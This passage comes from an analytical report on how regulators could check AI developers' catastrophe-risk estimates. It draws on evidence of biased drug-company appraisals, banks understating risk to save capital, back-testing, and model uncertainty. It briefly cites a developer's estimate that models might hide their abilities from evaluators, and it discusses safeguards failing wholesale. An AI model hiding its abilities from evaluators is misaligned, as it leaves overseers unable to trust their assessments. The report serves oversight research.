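The bias was clearest in studies that relied on a model, where analysts had the most freedom. Sponsorship roughly doubled the odds of a result below $50,000 in these studies. Xie and Zhou found no clear effect in studies based directly on a clinical trial, although there were far fewer of these. The bias was present in studies with middling and high scores for method and reporting, but absent from those with the lowest scores. A regulator that only checks whether an AI developer used approved methods could therefore miss the same problem.

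Part of the 33% may have an innocent explanation. Companies may sponsor studies of products they already expect to be good value, or withhold disappointing results. Miners and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing estimates for the same product, but they had only 27 appraisals.

These studies show bias in the central estimates, but they do not show whether companies also made their distributions too narrow. Requiring companies to propagate uncertainty would put a range around a biased central estimate without correcting it.

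### Did companies also understate their uncertainty?

The evidence about ranges is less direct. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* (Bae, Lee and Bae, 2022) examined 50 submissions from drug companies to South Korea's national health insurance. The companies ran 679 tests of parameter uncertainty in which they changed one input at a time. They chose the range arbitrarily in 48% of these tests, for example by adding and subtracting 20%, and used a 95% confidence interval in only 14%. Only 26 of the 50 submissions varied the drug's effectiveness relative to the alternative, one of the most important inputs.

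Bae and colleagues doubted that the ranges were wide enough. When companies changed their method of forecasting survival beyond the end of a trial, the cost per QALY typically moved by 12%, compared with 46% in an earlier study that used hypothetical data. From their experience in the insurer's economic subcommittee, they wrote that large uncertainty led to requests for more data or to negative appraisals, which would tempt companies to report less uncertainty.

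*Exploring Uncertainty in Economic Evaluations of Drugs and Medical Devices* (Ghabri, Hamers and Josselin, 2016) found that in 12 of 28 French submissions, companies had often failed to justify their ranges. According to *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, probabilistic analyses also commonly exclude the parameters of the survival forecast, even though the benefit of a cancer drug can depend heavily on them.

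Unjustified ranges don't prove gaming, because the university teams that Andronis and colleagues audited had no product to sell and often failed to justify their ranges too. Comparing companies' distributions with independent ones for the same inputs, or with later data, would give stronger evidence. Banking allows something close to the comparison with later data, because a bank's trading losses show within months whether its stated risk was too low.

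### How banks set their own capital requirements

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Under international standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, large banks may measure that risk with their own models if a supervisor approves. Capital is expensive to raise, so a bank saves money when its model produces a lower estimate of risk.

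The main measure of trading risk is value-at-risk (VaR). A bank's one-day 99% VaR is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the rules in force during the research described here, a bank had to calculate its 99% VaR over ten days and hold at least three times that amount in capital. A bank with a ten-day VaR of $300 million therefore needed at least $900 million, and lowering its estimate by a tenth would cut that requirement by $90 million.

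In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used data from 2002 to 2013 on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They counted exceptions, which are days when a bank lost more than its VaR. This test doesn't penalise banks for taking risks, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have an exception on one day in a hundred.

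The banks' models overstated risk when markets were calm and understated it during the financial crisis, when accuracy mattered most. An accurate model would produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A regulator looking only at the overall average of 0.54 would have missed both errors.

The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's share price had done badly, and when the financial system was under stress. Banks short of capital also raised their reported VaR less in response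 to recent market volatility, which suggests they chose convenient assumptions about volatility. The equivalent in a safety case would be a distribution that is too narrow.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found a similar pattern in how banks built their models. Reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data used, and banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Each choice could be defensible by itself, so this kind of gaming is hard to prove in any one case.

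### The same borrower under two sets of rules

A bank's lending is harder to check than its trading, because defaults take longer to appear. Since 2007, large German banks have been able to use their own estimates of the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital for the loan. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a single bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others.

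In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of the chance that a firm would default in the next year. They looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, one of which used its estimate to set capital while the other was still waiting for approval to do so. For the same firm, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined capital. At the median, that reduced the required capital by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

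Actual defaults were also higher than the banks predicted. Behn and colleagues put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an earlier version of the study, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.38%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. But when an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimated probability of default did not suddenly fall. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the rules changed. Behn and colleagues therefore think the new rules made the models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives, and they don't describe this as fraud. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if staff question alarming estimates more closely than reassuring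 ones, even if nobody decides to cheat.

### Back-testing with penalties

Regulators expected banks to be tempted to understate VaR, so they back-test it by comparing it with later losses. Four or fewer exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) in a year put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital multiplier is three in the green zone and rises with the number of exceptions to four in the red zone.

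Catching a small understatement of VaR takes a lot of data. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance. If a bank understates its VaR by 12% and its daily results follow a bell curve, exceptions become twice as common, but the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, with four or fewer exceptions. The bank also saves capital immediately, while any penalty comes later, so a bank that is desperate for capital may accept the risk.

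Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues think that fear of extra scrutiny kept banks in the green zone from understating their risk, while those in the yellow zone had less to lose. Bad models could explain part of the gap, since a bank with a bad model is more likely to reach the yellow zone and to keep having exceptions. But model quality is unlikely to drop sharply at exactly five exceptions.

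Back-testing worked less well for loans. Banks had to validate their models every year and adjust them if the estimates were inconsistent with actual defaults, but the underestimates persisted every year until the data ended in 2012. In drug appraisal, survival forecasts are rarely back-tested. NICE typically reviews its decisions after three years, but *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* reports that few reviews are thorough, except for medicines in the Cancer Drugs Fund.

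### Floors on what a model can save

A capital floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk model. In a hypothetical example, a standard formula requires €100 million of capital for a group of loans, and the floor is 70% of that. A bank whose model produces a figure of €40 million must still hold €70 million. The bank can still gain by understating its risk until the requirement falls to €70 million, but it has no reason to understate it further.

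The current international standards, Basel III, limit banks' modelling choices and use floors to limit how much capital they can save. Behn and colleagues support these limits, and found that banks underestimated risk more where they had more discretion. Their data are too old to show whether the limits work, so the evidence for floors mainly concerns what happens without them.

Simple rules have a weakness too, because they treat different levels of risk alike. Before 2007, banks had to hold the same capital for every loan in a broad category, so they could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in it. An AI regulator could create a similar problem by setting a floor, such as refusing to accept any estimate below 0.1% for the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. That would stop developers from claiming implausibly good safeguards, but a developer that really reduced the chance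 to 0.01% would get no credit for the last tenfold improvement. The regulator would also have to justify the 0.1% with much less data than bank supervisors have on loan defaults.

### Working models and independent reviewers

NICE requires companies to submit a working model as well as a report. A commissioned university group can then change the assumptions and rerun the model. *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis*, a review group's account of one appraisal, describes how the company supplied its model in confidence and the reviewers changed several of its main assumptions.

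Reviewing firms' models catches many mistakes. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) covers all 41 single technology appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported errors and 20 had at least five, although every model had already been validated in some way. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes in copying, logic or calculation.

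The reviewers also influence decisions. In *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017) studied 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the reviewers ran their own versions of the company's analysis, about eight or nine on average. They corrected a clear error in around a third of those 93 reports and tested a matter of judgement, such as the choice between reasonable data sources, in 89%. These analyses clearly influenced 72% of the draft recommendations and 47% of the final ones that Carroll and colleagues could assess. Some of the researchers worked for review groups, although nobody assessed their own team's reports.

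In the appraisal of rivaroxaban, a drug to prevent strokes, for example, the company estimated a cost of £18,883 per QALY. The reviewers ran 21 analyses of the main comparison and got figures as high as £62,568, and the committee's draft accepted that the cost could be that high. After the company submitted more analyses, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500, which was low enough to approve. The company came under pressure to defend its assumptions, but it also had another chance to submit favourable ones. Across the 100 appraisals, companies offered a discount or similar scheme after 23 of the draft recommendations, and 15 of those recommendations then became more favourable.

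Pressure for speed can also weaken independent review. In NICE's older process, university groups had time to build their own models. NICE introduced single technology appraisals to make decisions faster. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* reports that this reduced the groups' role to reviewing the company's data. NICE did so even though companies' results were known to be more optimistic than independent ones.

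### Which checks would work for AI

Working models and independent reviewers would transfer to AI most easily, because both can be used before a catastrophe has happened. Under NICE's arrangement, a company can keep its model confidential and still let reviewers rerun it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, but the misalignment rating consists of grades expressed in words, so METR had no calculation to rerun. NICE commissions its reviewers, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review.

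Back-testing is harder, because no regulator can wait long enough to check an estimate that, say, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. But a developer also makes, or could make, forecasts that can be checked within months, such as how many outside testers will get past its safeguards, how well its next model will score on a test, or how much a model will help volunteers in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial shows that such checks are possible.

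If a developer publishes 90% ranges for 20 such results, about two results should fall outside their ranges. Six misses would suggest overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have six or more only about 1% of the time if the results were independent. The results may not be independent, because one unexpected jump in capability could affect many of them at once. The regulator should also separately check forecasts made just before a major release, because the banks' good overall average hid their failures in the crisis.

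Counting only misses would encourage developers to publish very wide ranges. The interval score, a standard way to grade forecasts, avoids this by penalising width as well as misses. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the range, and lower is better. A forecast that 1% to 5% of test attacks will succeed scores 4 if the result is 3%, and 44 if the result is 7%. A range of 0% to 100% always scores 100, even though it can never miss.

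The developer must not control the questions or the measurements, because it could then pick easy questions and lenient testers. Even with that safeguard, good scores would mainly support the parts of a risk model that can be tested. A developer could forecast its safeguards' failure rate perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how many people will attempt an attack.

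## What goes wrong when doubt about the model itself is left out?

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs of a risk model but treats the model itself as correct. If the model has the wrong form or leaves out a scenario, better data on the inputs only narrow the range around a wrong answer. A rule that made AI developers propagate only the uncertainty in the inputs could therefore make their results look more certain than they are. Health economists have worked under roughly this kind of rule for two decades, and changing a model's structure has sometimes reversed its conclusion.

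### A one-in-a-billion estimate

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound, and for how likely a catastrophe would be in that case. The overall probability is the average of the probabilities of catastrophe in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for written safety arguments.

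Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possible flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Such errors also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

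Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated a less than two in a billion chance per year that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had estimated.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that hadn't. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the people who approved the collider had no way of knowing that a correction wouldn't raise it.

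*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who worked on the collider's safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so a number that small is very weak evidence about the actual risk.

If an argument that puts a risk close to zero is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other answer would be. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Doubt about the argument also matters much less when the original estimate is large, and might only change 10% to 10.001%. This problem would be serious for an AI developer that claimed a risk of one in ten million. It also affects a developer with a more modest claim if some plausible alternative model gives a much higher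 risk than the one it used.

### Adding a second model to the example

In the earlier catastrophe example, the developer multiplied together the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and the chance that it then succeeds. The mean was 0.019 events a year, above the threshold of 0.01.

Now suppose the developer gives a 5% weight to a different model, in which the safeguards always fail. This could happen if attackers shared a method that works for everyone, or stole the AI model's weights and ran it without safeguards. The middle factor becomes 1, and the mean under this alternative is 0.71 events a year. The overall mean is:

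0.95 × 0.0189 + 0.05 × 0.710 ≈ 0.053

To simulate this, the computer picks a model at the start of each run, choosing the alternative 5% of the time, and then draws the inputs as before.

| Summary of the yearly rate | Original model only | With 5% weight on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| 95th percentile | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| Chance of being above 0.01 | 17% | 21% |

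The mean nearly triples, and two-thirds of it now comes from the alternative model. The exceedance probability rises by only four percentage points, because a model with a 5% weight can add at most five. A regulator that looked only at the exceedance probability would miss most of the change.

Doubt in the other direction has much less effect. If the developer instead gave 5% weight to a model in which the safeguards never fail, the mean would fall only from 0.0189 to 0.0180.

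Leaving out the alternative model also distorts decisions about research. In the earlier calculation, deployment was worthwhile if the expected rate was below 0.025 events a year, and learning the true chance of getting past the safeguards was worth about 0.34 units a year. With the alternative included, that information is worth nothing, because the alternative alone would contribute 0.035 events a year, and the developer would withhold the AI model even if the safeguards turned out to be perfect under the original model. Finding out which of the two models is right would be worth about 0.23 units a year. An analysis that considers only uncertainty about parameters would value that research at zero, because it assumes the original model is right.

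### What happened when health economists changed the model

An implantable defibrillator corrects dangerous heart rhythms. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) used records from 965 patients in Britain and Canada to compare the device with drug treatment. The records covered an average of 3.7 years per patient, but the model had to forecast costs and survival over a lifetime.

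The original model assumed that the risk of death stays constant after age 70. It gave a cost of about £17,000 per QALY and a 67% chance that the device was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. The analysis of parameter uncertainty was unusually thorough, covering all 59 inputs estimated from the data and the correlations between them.

Jackson and colleagues then replaced the constant risk of death with curves in which the risk keeps changing with age. All the curves fitted the data reasonably well, but they diverged at ages over 80, and few patients were that old. With the best-fitting curve, the cost rose to about £38,000 per QALY and the probability of being cost-effective fell from 67% to 6%. Some structural choices mattered far less. Changing which patient characteristics affected hospital admissions and length of stay left the probability between 67% and 69%.

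In *The Cloudy Crystal Ball of Cost-Effectiveness Studies*, Frederix reports that the results of 11 published analyses of breast cancer treatment varied more than 20-fold, even though all used data from the same clinical trial. In *Impact of Structural Differences on the Modeled Cost-Effectiveness of Noninvasive Prenatal Testing*, Salisbury, Pearce and colleagues found that differences in model structure could change the conclusion about whether a prenatal test was worth its cost.

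Analysts often leave their modeling choices untested. Bae and colleagues found that, of the 48 South Korean submissions that used a model, only 58% included a sensitivity analysis of the model's assumptions. In eight cases, the company relied on a survival forecast without testing it.

In Britain, *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) concluded from two literature reviews that analysts had paid little attention to structural uncertainty. Those who did address it commonly showed results under several assumptions and left the decision maker to judge which was credible. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) still described this informal approach as the usual one.

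Official guidance may be part of the reason. In *Towards a New Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Health Technology Assessment*, Ghabri, Cleemput and Josselin (2017) found that most national guidelines explained fairly well how to deal with parameter uncertainty but gave no explicit, practical instructions for structural uncertainty, which had no standard definition.

Reviewers have therefore had to raise the problem. Colrat, Cotte and colleagues found in *Structural Uncertainty (SU) in Model-Based Economics Appraisal (MBEA)* that the French health authority, HAS, identified structural uncertainty in 197 of 212 published opinions on companies' economic models between 2014 and 2025. Several of the researchers work for Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company with an interest in how agencies judge these models. The count also records what HAS noticed rather than what companies tested.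 Still, it suggests structural doubts are normal even in a field with clinical trials and decades of practice. An AI regulator that required developers to quantify only parameter uncertainty should expect them to leave most structural doubts for reviewers to find.

### Ways to include structural doubt

The simplest method is to rerun the model under different assumptions, or scenarios, as NICE's current manual asks. This shows which assumptions matter, but not how likely each one is. *Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Models*, by Sharples, Jackson and colleagues, gives six versions of a defibrillator analysis, with results from £18,800 to £31,300 per QALY. All five alternatives made the device look better value than the base case did, which could suggest that the base case was cautious. Other scenarios, such as the survival curves above, would have suggested the opposite. A developer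 that picks its own scenarios can easily pick ones that give the impression it wants.

A weighted average of the models gives a single answer. Jackson and colleagues weighted each of their ten models by the probability that it would best predict a new set of similar patients. The averaged chance of being cost-effective was 23% or 25%, depending on how they measured predictive ability.

The weights were much less stable. The best-fitting model received a weight of 66% by one measure and 47% by the other, while two simpler formulas gave it 95% and over 99%. With either of those higher weights, the averaged probability would have been close to that model's 6%.

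Data can also test only part of a model. *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (Strong, Oakley and Chilcott, 2012) points out that researchers almost never observe the lifetime costs and benefits that a health model predicts. They may use two years of results for a drug to weight ten-year forecasts, but this doesn't test the other assumptions those forecasts share. AI developers have no catastrophes to compare with their models, so their weights would come mostly from judgement. Averaging can also hide disagreement between models, as it did when the Reactor Safety Study combined two models of control rod failure. A developer that averages models should also publish each model's result.

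In *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, Bojke, Claxton and colleagues object to averaging whole models and prefer to turn the structural choice into an input. In the catastrophe example, the developer could add an input, s, for the share of attempts that use a method no safeguard stops. The chance of getting past the safeguards then becomes s + (1 − s) × B, where B is the chance for all other attempts. The developer can give s a distribution, update it as testers find such methods, and calculate what it would be worth to know s exactly. Bojke and colleagues say that only this approach can show whether more research on a structural question is worthwhile. But it works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of.

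A discrepancy term accounts for doubt about the model without a list of alternatives. The analyst estimates how far the model's answer could be from the truth even if every input were correct, and adds an error of that size. Strong and colleagues tried this on a model of whether doctors should prescribe exercise. They thought the error in the final result would be too hard to judge directly, so they went through the model's formulas one at a time and asked whether each would give the right answer from the right inputs. Where a formula might not, they added an error term with a standard deviation of 5%, making 48 in total.

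| Version of the exercise model | Mean net benefit per person | 95% range | Chance of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty only | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With 48 error terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| After rebuilding the weakest part | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

The error terms made the range almost twice as wide. They also showed that most of the important structural doubt came from how the model calculated the share of people with each disease. When Strong and colleagues rebuilt that part so that people gradually gave up exercising, instead of keeping the same habits for good, the average benefit fell by about 70%.

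The error terms had not predicted this fall because they were centred on zero, so they widened the range without moving the average. The 5% was also the researchers' own informal judgement. They identified the same weak part of the model when they doubled or halved it, but they recommended a more careful method for anyone who wanted to rely on the final probability. For AI, the errors that matter most are one-sided and much larger than 5%, so small symmetrical error terms would give false reassurance. The line-by-line search for weak formulas would be more useful.

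When people can't agree on a weight, the analyst can give bounds instead. If the weight on failed safeguards is between 0% and 10%, the mean in the catastrophe example is between 0.019 and 0.088 events a year. Bounds avoid inventing a precise weight, and Lewis and colleagues preferred them for nuclear inputs with very little data. But someone still has to justify the 10% limit, and the resulting range includes the break-even rate of 0.025, so it doesn't settle whether to deploy.

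Finally, separate teams can model the same system. American researchers do this for breast cancer screening, and *Reflecting on 20 years of breast cancer modeling in CISNET* describes how they report both the average and the range across their models. They consider model structure the dominant source of uncertainty. In a test, the models closely reproduced the results of a British trial of mammography for women in their forties, which the researchers had not used to build them.

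Separate teams can also catch ordinary mistakes, which the other methods mostly miss. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove errors. They also suggest that one team attempt an objective assessment while a second team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate a risk. The main weakness is that teams who read the same papers and use the same data can make the same mistake, which makes the range of estimates across their models too narrow. The work is also slow and expensive, so an AI developer that reports every few months could probably use a second team only for the parts of its risk model that matter most.

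### Are the weights arbitrary?

Most of these methods require someone to estimate how likely a model is to be wrong, and critics can reasonably object that such a number has no objective basis. The 5% in the catastrophe example is invented, and a developer could instead choose 0.5%, which would put the mean at 0.022 and make deployment look worthwhile.

Leaving out the alternative gives it a weight of zero, which is harder to defend than 0.5% or 5%. Nobody seriously believes that an AI model's safeguards could never fail all at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that rough expert judgement about AI catastrophe may be all there is when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is itself a choice. It draws a comparison with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials either.

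This shows that a developer needs some weight, but not which weight is right. Often the developer doesn't need an exact figure, because it can calculate the weight at which its decision would change. In the catastrophe example, that weight is about 0.9%, so people who think the chance of complete safeguard failure is 3% and people who think it is 20% can agree that the developer shouldn't deploy. Only someone who thinks the chance is below 0.9% would disagree, and that person can be asked for evidence.

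Ord and colleagues used similar reasoning for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They admitted that nobody knew the true chance of disaster given a flaw, but thought anyone relying on a figure that low should have to argue for it.

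Break-even weights have to cover all the alternatives together. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a long list of problems one at a time. Suppose a developer considers two alternatives, each as bad as complete safeguard failure, and gives each a weight of 0.6%. Each is below the break-even weight of 0.9%, but their total of 1.2% is above it.

Another objection is that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since no safety argument is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Developers of frontier AI can't use this answer, because they have already described specific ways their models could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, so the case for caution doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an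 enormous harm.

### Where AI risk models are most exposed

Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient amounts to giving missing pathways a low weight. Evidence from drug appraisal suggests that one organisation's list of doubts is rarely complete. Colrat, Greaud and colleagues, in *Structural Uncertainty in Model-Based Economic Evaluations*, compared how NICE and HAS reviewed the same drugs for the same uses. They sorted each agency's structural concerns into six broad categories. The agencies raised concerns in exactly the same categories in only 3 of 101 pairs of reviews, and they shared no category in 21 pairs. The agencies may have reviewed somewhat different models, which would explain part of the difference.

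Separate lists can also help estimate roughly how many pathways are missing. Suppose two teams independently list eight pathways to catastrophe each, and four appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's pathways, which suggests that it finds about half of all pathways, so there are probably about 16. The two lists contain 12 different pathways, so about four are probably on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same obscure pathways, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful the missing ones are. It would still be better evidence of how many are missing than one team's failure to think of a ninth pathway.

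When several claims depend on the same premise, the simulation has to sample at the start of each run whether the premise holds, and then change every figure that depends on it. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's report, a 15% chance that models could hide their abilities raised the probability of pervasive misalignment from about 1% to about 5.5%. A developer that slightly widened the range for each argument separately would miss this increase.

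Capabilities can also change before the next report. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on July 15, and its next report could be up to six months later. Like the defibrillator analysts, a developer has data for one period and must make a claim about a later one. If there is a 10% chance that a new AI model or better tools will make attacks ten times as likely to succeed before the next report, the expected success rate at the end of the period is 1.9 times the current one. More tests of the July models would not reduce that doubt. The developer could limit it by stating a capability level at which its estimate expires.

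Regulators' checklists can also go out of date. Before HAS updated its guidelines in 2020, it raised the concern that a drug's effect might fade over time in 16 instances, and afterwards it did so in 52. Colrat and colleagues had to classify this concern as "other" because the standard list of structural uncertainties had no category for it.

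## How have decision makers used uncertainty analyses?

Decision makers have mostly relied on the central estimate, even when they also had an uncertainty analysis. At NICE, the cost per QALY has predicted decisions much better than any measure of uncertainty. But its committees seem to demand better value when the evidence is weak, and they sometimes reject a treatment despite a high calculated probability that it is cost-effective, because they doubt the model used to calculate that probability.

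### What predicts NICE's decisions

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, studied the appraisals that NICE published by the end of 2011. They split 229 appraisals into 763 decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients. About 430 of these had a cost per QALY usable in a statistical model. Cost per QALY alone correctly classified 82% of the decisions.

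The model's 82% accuracy is only 15 percentage points better than always guessing "yes", since NICE recommended 67% of these treatments. The model also correctly predicted only 59% of the refusals. But the cost per QALY was by far the best predictor. Adding 17 other variables raised the accuracy to 85%, and those 17 alone reached only 73%.

Two of the 17 variables measured uncertainty (how widely the cost estimates ranged and whether the analysis included PSA), and neither had a statistically significant effect. In the most accurate version of the model, a treatment with one plausible cost had a 50% chance of approval at about £48,000 per QALY. If the cost could plausibly be £10,000 higher or lower, that threshold fell to about £43,500, so uncertainty made the committee only slightly stricter.

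The study probably understates the effect of uncertainty on NICE's decisions. Its model leaves out 70 treatments that NICE refused for lack of clinical evidence, because they had no usable cost per QALY, and uncertainty may have mattered most in those decisions. Dakin and colleagues also couldn't test the probabilities from probabilistic sensitivity analyses, because many appraisals didn't include them. When they read the decisions their model predicted badly, they found that substantial uncertainty was a common reason for refusal.

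Other studies have found a larger role for the quality of the evidence. Dakin and colleagues cite an analysis of NICE's earliest decisions and an experiment with committee members that both found a significant effect of uncertainty. *Decision making by NICE* found that the outcomes of 65 appraisals were associated with whether a trial had shown a statistically significant benefit. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* found that the odds of approval were about five times as high for drugs whose trials had a low risk of bias as for those whose trials had a high risk, although the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 24.

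Uncertainty sometimes rightly has no effect on a decision. Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues examined 29 cancer appraisals from 2014 to 2016 in *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* (2018). NICE approved at least some use of the drug in 15 of the 19 appraisals with highly uncertain evidence (79%) and in 8 of the other 10 (80%). For enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug, the committee accepted that the cost per quality-adjusted life year was uncertain but was satisfied that it would stay below £30,000.

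### When committees doubt the model

Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, found 31 decisions for which NICE's documents gave a probability that the treatment was cost-effective. Some documents gave probabilities at several thresholds. At the lowest threshold given for each treatment, 10 treatments had a probability below 40%, and NICE recommended 2 of them. It recommended 17 of the 21 treatments with a probability above 40%.

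Adalsteinsson and Toumi suggest that 40% works as an unofficial cut-off. But a treatment with a lower cost per QALY is also more likely to be cost-effective, so the pattern could look much the same even if committees had ignored the probabilities. The sample is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

The exceptions were four treatments that NICE refused despite probabilities of cost-effectiveness above 40%, including dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, at 81%. In all four cases, the committee thought the economic evidence or the model was too uncertain. A probabilistic sensitivity analysis leaves out doubt about the model itself, so the committee was reasonable to give the 81% less weight.

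More recent committees have adjusted for uncertainty by changing the cost they are willing to accept. Bewicke-Copley, Woodhouse and colleagues, in *Determinants of Willingness to Pay Thresholds in NICE Oncology Technology Appraisals*, found 49 cancer appraisals from 2023 to mid-2025 in which the committee stated its threshold:

| How the committee described the uncertainty | £20,000 per QALY | £25,000 per QALY | £30,000 per QALY |
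|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| No explicit grade | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A drug that costs £27,000 per QALY would usually pass if the committee called the uncertainty low and fail if the committee called it high. Uncertainty therefore affects these decisions through a qualitative label that the committee chooses after discussion. The three drugs that had a £30,000 threshold despite high uncertainty all met a serious unmet need or had benefits that the QALY estimate missed.

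Drug companies object that NICE committees count uncertainty twice. According to ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), a report from the industry's British trade association, committees choose cautious assumptions for uncertain inputs and then allow for the uncertainty again when they decide what cost to accept. Suppose a drug's best estimate is £24,000 per QALY, and cautious assumptions raise it to £28,000. If the committee also lowers its threshold from £30,000 to £25,000, the drug fails, though it would have passed with either adjustment alone. The same could happen to an AI developer that used a pessimistic bound for its safeguards and then had to show 95% confidence in the result.

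### Should uncertainty count against an option?

Some health economists argue, reasonably, that NICE should go by the average result alone, however uncertain it is. The NHS makes many decisions, and if the errors are independent, good and bad surprises roughly cancel out. Refusing treatments because their benefits are uncertain then leaves patients less healthy overall. This argument is weaker for AI, because later successes can't make up for a large enough catastrophe.

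On this view, uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2006) set out this division in a conference paper but argue that it fails when an agency can't commission or require research. Their full article, *Dangerous omissions* (2011), explains that approving a treatment gives its maker less reason to study it further. Approval may also make a new trial unethical, because some patients in the trial would have to go without a treatment that the health service already considers worthwhile.

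The invented drug from the discussion of acceptability curves shows how much this can matter. At £25,000 per QALY, its average net benefit was £500 per patient, with a 47% chance that funding it was a mistake. Suppose 1,000 patients a year could use it for ten years, and a two-year trial would reveal its true value. After the trial, the NHS would fund the drug only if it was worth the money, which raises the average net benefit to about £2,585 per patient. The totals below leave out the cost of the trial:

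| Decision | Net benefit over ten years | If starting to use the drug also costs £3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now, which makes a trial impossible | £5.0 million | £2.0 million |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | £20.7 million | £19.1 million |
| Approve now and run the trial at the same time | £21.7 million | £18.7 million |

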